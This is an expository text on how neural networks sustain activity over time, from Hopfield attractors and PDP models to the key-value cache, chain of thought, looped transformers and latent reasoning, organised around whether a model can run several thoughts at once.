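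Milner (1957) objected that an assembly could not keep up a moderate level of activity. Cells that excite one another become more and more active until they all fire as fast as they can. The only other stable condition is silence, and neither fits Hebb's description. This is a serious problem if all the connections are excitatory, but a network that also has inhibitory connections can have stable states in which some units are on and others off.

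### The Hopfield network

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield designed a network with many such states. He wanted a memory that could retrieve a whole item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from one author's name and the year.

Each unit in a Hopfield network has two possible values. Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but he also considered 1 and −1, which make the arithmetic easier. To store a pattern, we set the weight between two units to 1 if the pattern gives them the same value and to −1 if it gives them different values. To store several patterns, we add up the weights for each. The weights are symmetric, so the connection from one unit to another is as strong as the connection back. No unit has a connection to itself.

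The network then updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. It multiplies the value of each other unit by the weight on its connection to the chosen unit and adds up the products. The chosen unit's value becomes 1 if the sum is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero.

Take four units that store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). The weight between the first two units is 1, as is the weight between the last two, and the other four weights are −1. Suppose the network starts in the state (1, 1, −1, 1), where the fourth unit has the wrong value. That unit receives

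(−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −3

so it flips to −1. The first two units receive 1 and the third receives −1, so none of them changes, whatever the order of the updates. Once the fourth unit has flipped, the units receive 3, 3, −3 and −3. Every input now agrees with the unit's value, and nothing changes any more. The network has recovered the stored pattern and will recreate it in every later cycle.

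Hopfield proved that a network of this kind always comes to rest. He defined a number called the energy, which depends on the current values s and the weights w:

E = −(the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs of units)

The stored pattern has an energy of −6, because all six pairs contribute 1 to the sum. The starting state has an energy of 0, because the three pairs that include the fourth unit contribute −1 each and cancel the other three. When one unit changes and the rest stay the same, the energy changes by

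ΔE = −(change in the unit's value) × (the unit's total input)

For the fourth unit, the value changes by −2 and the input is −3, so the energy falls by 6. The update rule always moves a unit towards the sign of its input, so the change and the input have the same sign and their product is positive. Every change therefore lowers the energy. Because the network has only a finite number of states (16 in this example), it must eventually reach one that no update can change.

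The proof relies on updating one unit at a time. In the state (1, 1, 1, 1), every unit of the example receives −1. If all four flip together, the state becomes (−1, −1, −1, −1). Every unit then receives 1, so they all flip back, and the network alternates between these two states forever. If the units update one by one, the network settles into the stored pattern when the third or fourth unit goes first, and into the opposite pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1), when the first or second does. The opposite pattern is also stable because the energy depends only on whether the units in each pair agree.

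### Two stored patterns at once

A Hopfield network can store many patterns in its weights, up to a limit. Hopfield simulated networks of 100 units with randomly chosen patterns. When he stored five, almost all were stable. When he stored 15, the network changed about half of them by only a few units but changed the rest greatly, so he put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. The cause is the same kind of interference as in superposition, because while the network recalls one pattern, each of the others adds a random amount to a unit's input. Stored patterns can also merge if they are too similar. Two that differed in only ten of the 100 units often did, while two that differed in 30 were usually both stable.

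Hopfield compared his network with a linear one, like the network that produces the smell of a rose or a steak from its look. Given a mixture of 60 per cent of one stimulus and 40 per cent of another, the linear network produces the two responses in the same proportions, while Hopfield's will most likely produce only the first response, in full. He regarded producing a single response as an advantage because the mixed response would generally be meaningless. But his network then loses one of the two contents, whereas the linear network keeps both active at the same time.

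A network of eight units is enough to see how this happens. Suppose it stores these two patterns:

(1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

(1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)

The patterns agree on the first two and the last two units and disagree on the four in the middle. An even mixture takes two of the middle values from each pattern, for example (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1). The four units on which the patterns agree receive inputs of 6 or −6, which strongly support their current values. The middle units each receive an input of 2 or −2 that opposes their current value. When one of them flips, the state becomes slightly closer to one pattern, and the remaining updates turn it fully into that pattern.

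Three patterns can form a stable mixture. If the network also stores (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), and each unit takes the value it has in at least two of the three patterns, the state is (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1). This state matches each pattern on six of the eight units, and every unit's input supports its value, so the network stays there. In a sense the state contains all three patterns, but none of them can develop further while it lasts. Such mixtures are one source of unintended stable states, which are fairly common. When Hopfield stored five patterns in 30 units and started from random states, about 10 per cent of the runs ended in a stable state with no obvious meaning.

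The simplest way for a Hopfield network to hold two patterns intact is to have two groups of units with no connections between them, like the modules Hinton and colleagues proposed. Each group then settles independently. The network as a whole still ends in a single stable state, but half of that state could change without affecting the other half.

### One pattern or one event

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a feedback network returns from nearby states. The stored pattern in the four-unit example is a fixed point, which is an attractor with only one state. The network recreates the same activations in every cycle, so it makes sense to speak of one pattern that lasts.

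Other activity also spans many cycles but keeps changing. The two-unit network with weights of 0.7 and 0.2 provides an example, because the sum of its activations shrinks by a tenth in every cycle. A small change gives it a longer memory:

x′ = 0.75x + 0.25y

y′ = 0.25x + 0.75y

The difference between the units still halves in each cycle, but their sum now stays the same. From (1, 0), the network settles at (0.5, 0.5). If an input then adds 0.1 to both units, the state becomes (0.6, 0.6) and stays there. Every state with equal activations is a fixed point, and together these states form a line attractor. The position on the line acts as a running total of past inputs.

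Activity may also loop through different states, as the four-unit network does when all its units update together. This loop is called a limit cycle, although each trip around it takes several cycles in the sense of single updates. Finally, activity may follow a path that it does not repeat, called a transient, whether or not the path leads to an attractor.

| Kind of activity | What happens from cycle to cycle | What lasts |
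|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | The same activations recur | One pattern |
| Line attractor | The activations stay the same until an input moves them along the line | One pattern at rest, one event while inputs move it |
| Limit cycle | A sequence of different states repeats | One event |
| Transient | Different states follow one another without repeating | One event |

A sequence of states counts as one event only if each state follows from the previous state and the current input, and the sequence has a beginning and an end, such as the arrival of an input and the return to rest. The second condition is needed because everything a network does between being switched on and switched off meets the first.

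Hopfield also tried networks of 30 units with random asymmetric weights, to which his proof does not apply. They usually settled into a stable state but occasionally alternated between two. Sometimes they wandered irregularly among roughly 25 states, all close to one particular state. This wandering could be classified as one pattern with some variation or as an event with many patterns, depending on how much difference between patterns one ignores.

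### A train of thought as a series of settled states

Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986), in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, used networks like Hopfield's in a theory of thinking. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing.) Each unit represented a hypothesis about the situation, and each weight represented how well two hypotheses fit together. Settling then amounts to finding an interpretation in which as many hypotheses as possible fit. Instead of energy, they used its negative, with a term added for the input, and called this goodness of fit.

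Their main example is a network that represents rooms. It has 40 units for descriptors such as "oven", "sofa" and "small". To find out which descriptors go together, they asked two people to imagine an office, a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, many times over, and to say which descriptors applied. This gave 16 descriptions of each type of room, or 80 in all. They calculated the weight between two units directly from these descriptions, without training:

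weight = ln [ P(both) × P(neither) / (P(first only) × P(second only)) ]

Here P is the proportion of descriptions in which the combination occurs. If two descriptors both applied to 30 of the 80 rooms, neither applied to 40, only the first applied to five, and only the second applied to five, the weight would be ln 48, or about 3.9. If all four combinations were equally common, the weight would be zero.

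Rumelhart and colleagues then fixed the units for "ceiling" and "oven" at 1 and let the network settle. It gradually turned on the units for a coffee cup, a sink and a refrigerator, then "small", a toaster and a coffeepot. It settled on a description of a typical kitchen, including a telephone and a clock. Fixing "desk", "bathtub", "sofa" or "bed" instead of "oven" led to a typical office, bathroom, living room or bedroom. The 40 units have about a trillion combinations of on and off, but when started from "ceiling" and one other descriptor, the network reached only these five combinations.

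When Rumelhart and colleagues fixed both "bed" and "sofa", the network settled into a sixth state, a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. This mixture is more useful than those in the Hopfield network, but it is still one room, not a bedroom and a living room side by side. The network could not even represent a room with two chairs, because it had only one set of units for each kind of object. The researchers suggested adding sets of units for the different roles chairs can play.

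The simulation illustrates the theory but is weak evidence about people. Rumelhart and colleagues said they had not designed a formal experiment, and they adjusted the data slightly to bring out certain points.

They described a train of thought as a series of such settled states. They supposed that the network takes a few tenths of a second to settle and then stays settled for about half a second. Anything that takes less than half a second would be a single parallel process, and anything that takes several seconds would be a sequence. They also suggested, while admitting that this was highly speculative, that consciousness normally contains one interpretation at a time. When the network settles unusually slowly, consciousness would contain an average of changing patterns, and the experience would be unclear.

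They made the familiar argument that a set of units can hold only one pattern at a time. But one pattern can have several contents, as the room network shows. Its units for a window and for drapes support each other so strongly that an office fits best with both on or both off. They form a small group that can switch on or off while the rest of the office stays the same. Rumelhart and colleagues themselves described a settled state as a combination of many such overlapping groups.

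A network that has settled also stays in the same state until its input changes, whereas people can think with their eyes closed. Hopfield had tried to make his network move from one stored pattern to the next by adding asymmetric weights, but it never followed more than four patterns in a row, and even those imperfectly. Rumelhart and colleagues used a second network instead. In their simulation of noughts and crosses, one network takes a board position and settles on a move. It has 18 units for the pieces on the board, nine for the possible moves, and 40 that detect features such as two pieces in an open line. An identical network, with the two players' pieces exchanged, takes the new position and settles on the opponent's reply. Each network's output is the other's input, so the pair can play an imaginary game. In the game Rumelhart and colleagues reported, the imagined opponent made a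 mistake early on, and the first network won.

These two networks are nearly separate processes, like the sender and receiver in a communication protocol. Each has its own state and settles according to its own weights, and they exchange only moves. Rumelhart and colleagues, however, treat the whole exchange as one train of thought, so a single train of thought may involve more than one process.

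### Fixed points in trained networks

Hopfield and the designers of the room network chose weights that would produce suitable stable states. When training sets the weights of a recurrent network, researchers have to search for such states afterwards. David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced the usual method in 2013. As *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) explains, it treats the network as a function F that turns the current activations h and the input x into the next activations, and searches for states where the quantity

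q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

is as small as possible. This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one cycle, so it is zero at a fixed point. For the original two-unit network, with weights of 0.7 and 0.2, q is 0.065 at (1, 0) and zero at (0, 0). At (0.1, 0.1) it is only 0.0001, although the network is not at rest there but is slowly losing activity. Researchers call such states slow points and usually include them in the analysis.

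The next step is to calculate how small disturbances develop near each point. The Jacobian is a table of the rates at which every activation affects every other one, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which independent combinations of activations grow or shrink. In the two-unit network they are 0.9 and 0.5. A factor close to 1 means that a disturbance lasts a long time, as it does along a line attractor.

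The method has found a small range of structures in networks trained on simple tasks, such as storing bits, producing a sine wave or making decisions that depend on context. Networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but generally have the same arrangement of fixed points. Producing a sine wave requires a limit cycle. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), a 100-unit network receives an input that sets the frequency. The input stays constant, but a weighted sum of the network's activations rises and falls at that frequency.

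Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network trained on 15 related tasks reuses the same structures for several of them. Tasks that require remembering a continuous quantity, such as a direction, can share a ring attractor, which is a line attractor bent into a circle. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) analysed a network trained on the same tasks and found that the ring depends on the input. One input, the fixation signal, is on while the network has to remember and goes off when it should respond. In a memory task, the network had a single fixed point with the signal off and a ring of fixed points with the signal near full strength. A change of input can therefore create or remove a network's attractors without any change to its weights.

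Networks can also use more distinct activity patterns for different tasks. *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026) compared two recurrent networks that produce movements. In one, a rule input specifies the movement, and the activity for different movements used nearly the same combinations of units. In the other, small learned components called adapters modify a shared recurrent core, and the activity for different movements overlapped much less. The core's recurrent weights stayed the same throughout, so tasks that share weights need not share activity patterns.

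None of this shows two tasks running at the same time. In the network with 15 tasks, for example, the input selects one task for each trial. Even if separate tasks have separate patterns, those patterns could still strongly influence each other if both were active.

Fixed points and eigenvalues cannot settle whether there is such an influence. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) makes this point with two small linear networks that behave identically but have different connections. A similar pair would be

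x′ = 0.9x + cy

y′ = 0.5y

with c = 0 in one network and c = 0.4 in the other. If both start at (1, 0), y stays at zero and x shrinks by a tenth per cycle in each of them. Their eigenvalues are also the same, 0.9 and 0.5. But if we add 0.1 to y at the start, x after one cycle is 0.94 in the second network and still 0.9 in the first. Only this test of independence reveals that x depends on y in one network and not in the other.

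The same paper applied disturbances to a 256-unit network trained on the 15 tasks. The effects stayed comparatively local in tasks that require an immediate reaction, but followed pathways that spanned the delay in memory tasks. This result is better evidence of persistence than a long-lasting pattern alone, because it traces later activity back to earlier activity. It does not show that several such pathways operate independently within one trial.

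### Whether one thought is one attractor

The theory of Rumelhart and colleagues suggests that one thought is one attractor. This definition has advantages, because an attractor lasts for many cycles, survives small disturbances and involves all the units that contribute to it. It also gives a definite number of basic interpretations in the room network, but it fits other networks badly.

Some activity lasts a long time without settling. In the original two-unit network, the only attractor is (0, 0), where there is no activity, and the sum takes many cycles to fade. If the sum carries the memory of an input, the useful activity is over by the time the network reaches its attractor. A line attractor, by contrast, contains a continuous range of fixed points, so it seems arbitrary whether to call a move from 0.5 to 0.51 a new thought or a slight change in the old one.

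Trained networks can also remember without using fixed points. In context-dependent integration, a network adds up evidence over time, and the context determines which evidence matters. The usual solution has two line attractors, one for each context. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looked for other solutions to such tasks and found networks that did not move along fixed or slow points while adding up the evidence. These networks had unstable fixed points with oscillations around them, but apparently did not use these to store the total, at least not directly. If a running total can be the content of a thought, these networks have such a thought without using an attractor to hold it.

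A thought could be defined as any lawful event, whether or not it ends in an attractor. This definition covers both Hebb's assemblies and the transients, but events are often nested. In the simulation of noughts and crosses, the activations change many times before the network settles on a move, and several moves make up a game. Even in the original two-unit network, someone interested in the difference would soon say the network has nearly settled, while someone interested in the sum would say it has not. McClelland and colleagues allowed for something like this when they wrote that the sequence of human thought may not be discrete.

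The most serious objection to treating each attractor as one thought is that one attractor can hold several independent contents. A network that stores three separate bits needs at least eight stable states, one for each combination, and is in only one of them at a time. When an input changes the first bit, the network moves to a different attractor, but the other two bits keep their values. On this view, the whole thought has been replaced, even though two of its three contents remain.

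## Loops in language models

Attractors and other long-lasting activity depend on feedback, and a standard transformer has none within a forward pass. A loop forms only when the model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Whether a train of thought could run through this loop depends on what is carried over from one pass to the next.

### Two tokens, step by step

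Suppose a transformer with 24 layers receives the prompt "The capital of France is", and each word is one token. In the first pass, the model processes the five positions together, and the software stores every layer's keys and values in the key-value cache. If we treat all the heads in a layer as one, the cache then holds 24 × 5 = 120 pairs of keys and values. The software uses the vocabulary scores at the last position to choose a token, say "Paris".

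The software then discards the residual-stream vectors, the queries, the attention fractions and the scores. If "Paris" had a probability of 80 per cent and "located" had 10 per cent, the chosen token contains no information about the runner-up.

The second pass processes only one new position. It starts from the model's stored vector for the token "Paris", which would be the same if a person had typed the word. At each layer, the model adds one key and one value to the cache and compares the new query with the six keys now stored for that layer. The cache grows to 144 key-value pairs, and the final vector gives the scores for the token after "Paris".

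Layer 10 reads only the cache entries of layer 10, which depend on what layers 1 to 9 computed at earlier positions. What layer 10 computed at the word "is" can affect layers 11 to 24 at "Paris", but it cannot affect layers 1 to 10 there except through the chosen token, which is the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom.

This limits how long a computation can go on without showing up in the text. When each step in a chain needs the result of the one before, every step has to happen in a higher layer than the previous step, at the same position or a later one, unless the chain passes through a token. If each layer does one step, the chain can have at most 24 steps without passing through a token, however long the text is. The cache can preserve a content for thousands of tokens, but the model can't keep developing that content past the last layer without writing a token.

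### Depth as a substitute for time

Layers can still reproduce a few cycles of a feedback network. Three layers that each apply the weights 0.7 and 0.2 turn the state (1, 0) into (0.427, 0.302), as three cycles of the two-unit network do. A network with 24 layers can reproduce 24 cycles in this way.

A model can sometimes carry out a loop with fewer layers than the loop has cycles. Suppose a text lists 1,000 arrows in random order, each leading from one name to another, and the model has to find where the chain from a certain name ends. Following the arrows one at a time may take 1,000 steps. But if all positions work in parallel, the model can first find where two arrows lead from every name, then four, then eight. Ten doublings cover 1,024 arrows, and 20 cover a million. The number of layers must still grow with the length of the chain, but it grows very slowly.

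William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if it writes no intermediate text and its numbers have limited precision. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of majority-vote gates whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. If a widely held conjecture is true, TC⁰ excludes graph reachability, the problem of deciding whether a path of arrows leads from one point to another when several arrows may leave each point.

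Written reasoning, or chain of thought, gets around this limit. Each token the model writes carries an intermediate result back to the first layer, so the model can process it through all its layers again. Merrill and Sabharwal studied how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), if the number of steps is bounded by some power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by some power of the input length.

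The problem of graph reachability shows how layers and written steps can replace each other. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Merrill and Sabharwal proved a transformer can solve this problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. For a transformer of fixed depth, the best known method takes on the order of n² written steps on a graph with n points.

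The theorems are about growth, so they do not imply that a particular 93-layer model will fail on a particular text. They also describe what a model could do with some choice of weights, which training may not produce.

### Models that reapply the same layers

Some language models have a loop inside the forward pass. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. Two layers first turn the tokens into vectors, e. A core of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two more layers turn the result into scores. The core follows the rule

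sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where R is the core and s is the state, which consists of one vector for each position. The state starts as random noise, and the core receives e again in every loop. With 32 loops, the eight layers act like a network of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied randomly during training, with an average of about 32, so that users could choose it later.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. One has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and the other has 2.6 billion in 48. Both run the whole stack of layers four times. The researchers started with eight loops but reduced this to four because training became unstable.

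Both teams measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with different numbers of loops.

| Huginn: loops | Correct (per cent) | Ouro 1.4B: loops | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 1 | 63.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 2 | 80.3 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 3 | 83.3 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 4 | 84.0 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 8 | 82.1 |

In both models, the first few loops bring most of the improvement. The two models' scores are not comparable, because Ouro trained on almost ten times as much text and was given eight worked examples before each question. Harder tasks depend more on the loops. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huginn solved none with one loop and 35 to 42 per cent with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the scoring extracts the answers.

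Running a model for more loops than it was trained with can make it less accurate. After further training on written reasoning, the larger Ouro model solved 76 per cent of the competition problems in OlympiadBench with four loops, but 39 per cent with eight.

It is harder to tell whether looping itself helps or whether any extra computation would. Geiping and colleagues compared Huginn with a twin that ran the core only once, but the twin also did far less computation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with small networks, which had to calculate the remainder when expressions such as (a × b) + c are divided by 23, without writing out any steps. On expressions with up to 24 operations, two layers gave the right answer 7.5 per cent of the time when run once and 78 per cent when run six times. Twelve different layers, which do as much computation as two layers run six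 times, reached only 35 per cent. Three layers run four times reached 92 per cent.

In another experiment, networks could memorise about two bits of facts per parameter, with or without loops. This is expected if depth stands in for time, because extra cycles let a network combine facts but give it no new parameters to store them in. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared models that looped four layers up to 12 times with models that had more layers. On simple reasoning tasks, adding loops had 1.19 times the effect of adding layers.

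*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop delays the next token and that, in standard implementations, the cache grows in proportion to the number of loops.

A loop in the design may also do nothing. In an earlier attempt to train Huginn, the model learned to ignore the incoming state and predicted text as well with one loop as with 32. A diagram of that network would have shown feedback, but no test of its activations would have found a lasting process.

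### Settling, circling and drifting

Geiping and colleagues followed Huginn's state over many loops for a few selected tokens. The state often settled at a fixed point. For some tokens it circled instead, as it did for "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette. For the token "wrong" in another prompt, it drifted steadily in one direction, and the researchers thought the model might use this drift to count loops.

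A broader study suggests such motion is unusual. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined four looped models, mostly on 256 problems from GSM8K. On all but a small minority of tokens, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Meta's Llama converted to looping approached fixed points. The smaller Ouro model kept drifting and never reached one.

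In this study, a fixed point means that the state is the same each time the core finishes a loop. The state still changes within the loop. A core with four layers, for example, may take it from A to B to C to D and back to A. The network has therefore come to rest if its state is checked once per loop, but is in a limit cycle if its state is checked after every layer.

Part of the difference between the models probably comes from whether they receive the input again in every loop, as Huginn does and Ouro does not. Leaving out the nonlinear steps, and treating the state as a single number, one loop is

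x′ = ρx + e

With e = 3 and ρ = 0.25, the state goes from 0 to 3, 3.75 and 3.94, and approaches 4. With ρ = 1, it goes from 0 to 3, 6 and 9, and keeps growing. Blayney and colleagues trained small models, based on a 140-million-parameter version of Parcae, in which they could set ρ directly. With ρ = 1, the activations kept growing, and the predictions got worse when the model ran more loops than it had in training. With ρ = 0.25, both remained steady.

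The circling and drifting could be part of the computation or a by-product of it. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that an orbit may be a disturbance that fades slowly after the useful computation is over. It also cites evidence that models with the same design and performance can develop different kinds of motion, which makes it less likely that orbits are essential.

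Settling is just as hard to interpret. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained 64 small looped transformers to perfect accuracy on problems of familiar lengths. On longer problems, some failed completely and others got everything right. Measurements of the last loops could not distinguish these two groups, because the difference had arisen earlier and the state had stopped changing in all the models by then. A model also need not settle to be useful. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a trained model that gives useful answers before it reaches a fixed point. The event that produces the answer in these models is a transient, which ends at an attractor if there is one.

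The positions in a text also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counted a token in Huginn as settled when its vector changed by less than 2 per cent in a loop. The number of loops this took correlated only weakly with the token's place in the text (0.14). *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* describes looped models as able to generate several "latent thoughts" in each iteration. One could regard every position as a separate process, though each can depend only on the positions before it, so the first evolves independently of all the others.

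None of these loops normally extends from one token to the next. Huginn's state starts from fresh noise for every new token. When Geiping and colleagues started it from the previous token's final state instead, the model needed one or two fewer loops on average. They also found that the state follows similar paths from different starting points and ends up in the same place or the same orbit. To the extent that this is true, reusing the old state saves loops but has little influence on the result, so the old state does not work as a memory.

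Later tokens can still attend to the keys and values that each loop stores in the cache. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested which of these matter while Ouro generates text. When they kept only the entries from the fourth and final loop, the score on GSM8K stayed at 78.9 per cent. When they kept only those from the first loop, it fell to 18.7 per cent. The rest of the answer therefore depends almost entirely on the entries from each token's final loop. However, sharing entries between loops while the model processed the prompt lowered the score by more than ten points.

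### A vector in place of a word

When a model reasons in writing, its first layer receives very little information from the previous pass. Huginn chooses each token from 65,536 options, so a token carries at most 16 bits, although the vector used to choose it has 5,280 entries. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which feeds the final vector back in as the next input. The model does this for a few steps and then answers in words. This creates a full loop from the last layer to the first, without the information loss of choosing a token.

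Such a vector might contain several possibilities at once, where a written step has to commit to one. Zhu, Hao and colleagues proved that this can work for graph reachability. Take a graph with six arrows:

A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F, H→G

The question is whether F or G can be reached from A. In this construction, every point of the graph has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and the first vector contains only A. A two-layer transformer then extends the search by one arrow at each step.

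1. The first layer copies the start and end of each arrow to the position in the prompt where that arrow's description ends.
2. The second layer uses the current vector as a query and the starts of the arrows as keys. Attention goes to every arrow whose start is in the vector, and the ends of those arrows are added to it.
3. The feedforward block removes any point with a very small weight and makes the remaining weights equal.

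After the first step, the vector contains A, B and C. Four arrows now match, ending at B, C, D and E, and each receives about a quarter of the attention.

| Steps taken | Points in the vector | Weight of each point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

To answer, the model compares the vector with the two candidates. F has a weight of 0.41 and G has none, so it answers F. A model that writes one point at a time might go from A to B and D, reach a dead end, and have to go back. The number of vectors needed depends on the longest of the shortest routes, which may be far smaller than n². However, nobody had proved that written reasoning needs n² steps, so the theorem does not establish how large the advantage is.

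The researchers also trained a two-layer network on puzzles of this kind that take three or four steps, and it solved nearly all of them. A two-layer network that wrote out its reasoning solved about 75 per cent, a 12-layer one solved 83 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The training examples showed only one correct route for each puzzle, but the vectors still resembled all the reachable points more than the unreachable ones. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of the training, in which attention's bias towards matching arrows stops growing at some point, so the network never narrows to a single branch.

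The trained network distributed its attention less evenly than the construction did. Its search began broadly and then concentrated on one route. In the first step, arrows that started from a reachable point received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other arrows. By the fourth step, these scores were 0.29 and 0.12, while arrows on the correct route received 2.23.

After two steps, the vector holds one thought if a thought is an activation pattern, and five if a thought is a content. The episode reading is harder to apply, but a small change to the vector in the example helps. If someone removes C after the first step, D still appears on time because it depends only on B. C returns in the next step because A is still in the vector, so E and F arrive one step late. The branches through B and C therefore have separable states, develop independently, and respond to specific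 changes. They come close to being separate processes, though very short ones.

The branches are independent only up to a point. Attention fractions add up to one, so with 400 matching arrows each would receive only 1/400 of the attention, and the filter might remove real points along with the noise. The vector also records which points the search has reached but not how it reached them. If D and E both led to F, the two branches would merge and nothing in the vector would show that there had been two, which is a form of the binding problem. All the branches follow the same rule and help answer the same question. It therefore seems more natural to describe them as one search with several contents, although they count as distinct episodes until they meet.

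The evidence for even this much is indirect in the trained network. Zhu, Hao and colleagues measured attention and similarity, but did not report removing one branch to see whether the others continued. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) comes closer to that test by disturbing Coconut's vectors and, for comparison, the tokens of written reasoning.

### Fast and slow modules

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a recurrent design published by Guan Wang and colleagues in June 2025, seems made for separate processes. It has two connected modules, a slow one for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed computation, and the fast module updates several times for each update of the slow one. Wang and colleagues reported that this brain-inspired model, with only 27 million parameters and 1,000 training tasks, scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the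 solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the model on hidden puzzles. The model scored 32 per cent, which was impressive for its small size, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. For *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. Much of the performance came from an outer loop, in which the whole model runs again on its own latest result, and this loop mattered most during training. The model also learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another, relying mainly on memorising solutions to the particular tasks used in the evaluation.

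The later Tiny Recursive Model provides similar evidence. It has a single network with about 7 million parameters and, according to ARC Prize, scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise reports that HRM's gains may come largely from recurrence rather than the hierarchy. It is also uncertain how much of the Tiny Recursive Model's score is due to recursion. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) lists extra computation at test time and puzzle-specific assumptions as other possible sources.

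ARC Prize's experiments show that the division into fast and slow modules was not needed for the score, but they did not measure how strongly each module's next state depends on the other's. The Tiny Recursive Model uses a single network to update two separate states, one for the current answer and one for intermediate work, so counting a model's networks is not a reliable way to count its processes.

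### Text, cache and state

Something can persist from one token to the next in three ways, which differ in what a thought could do while it lasts.

Text is the most durable because it survives when the software shuts down, so someone can continue a conversation the next day on another server. In a standard transformer with fixed weights, the new server can rebuild the whole cache from the tokens, apart from rounding errors. A train of thought that persists as text can continue for as long as there is room to write, but the model has to write it one token at a time.

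While the model is running, however, it does not process older words again, so they affect the next token only through the cache. The cache contains much more detail than the words, including intermediate results that the model never output. But its entries do not change or act on each other. An unstated plan could remain there for a thousand tokens, and later positions could use it, without any continuing activity. Hebb's assemblies, by contrast, lasted only as long as their cells kept firing.

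A continuously updated state works more like an assembly, because each value replaces the previous one and depends on it. Huginn has such a state, but only while it computes a single token. Coconut feeds vectors from its last layer back into its first for several steps, until the model returns to words. Kimi K3's delta-rule layers keep their memories throughout a text and correct them at every token, based on what the memories already contain. This is real feedback in a large released model, but each memory affects only its own layer and those above it until the model produces a word and feeds it back into the first layer.

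## Small networks trained to do several things at once

Researchers can build a task from a known number of independent parts, train a small network on it, and check whether the network keeps the parts separate. This gives them a correct answer to compare their measurements with, which they lack for large language models because nobody can say in advance how many separate states such a model should have.

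### Two hidden processes behind four letters

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences of tokens that several hidden processes produce together. Their smallest example has two processes, each of which is either off or on. A process that is off always emits a 1, then either switches on or stays off. A process that is on either emits a 0 and switches off, or emits a 1 and stays on. Suppose each of these options has a probability of one half.

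An observer who sees only the digits of one process usually can't be certain whether it is on, but can update the probability that it is on after each digit. A 0 means the process has just switched off, so the probability drops to 0. Each 1 that follows raises it, first to 1/2, then to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. This probability contains all the information in the past digits about future ones.

Suppose two such processes run side by side and the observer sees only one letter per step: A for the digits 0 and 0, B for 0 and 1, C for 1 and 0, and D for 1 and 1. The letters themselves don't indicate that each stands for two digits. The observer could keep track of the processes in two ways. A joint representation has a probability for each of the four combinations of on and off. These add up to 1, so three numbers specify them. A factored representation has only two numbers, the probability that the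 first process is on and the probability that the second is.

If these two probabilities are 2/3 and 1/2, the four joint ones are 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. These are products of the separate probabilities, so the third number adds no information. When the letter D arrives, the first probability rises to 3/4 and the second to 2/3. Each update uses only the letter and the old probability for the same process, so the two quantities pass the test of independence. Shai and colleagues proved that a factored representation loses no information as long as the processes start out uncorrelated and are conditionally independent, which means that, given the token, the state of each process changes independently of the others.

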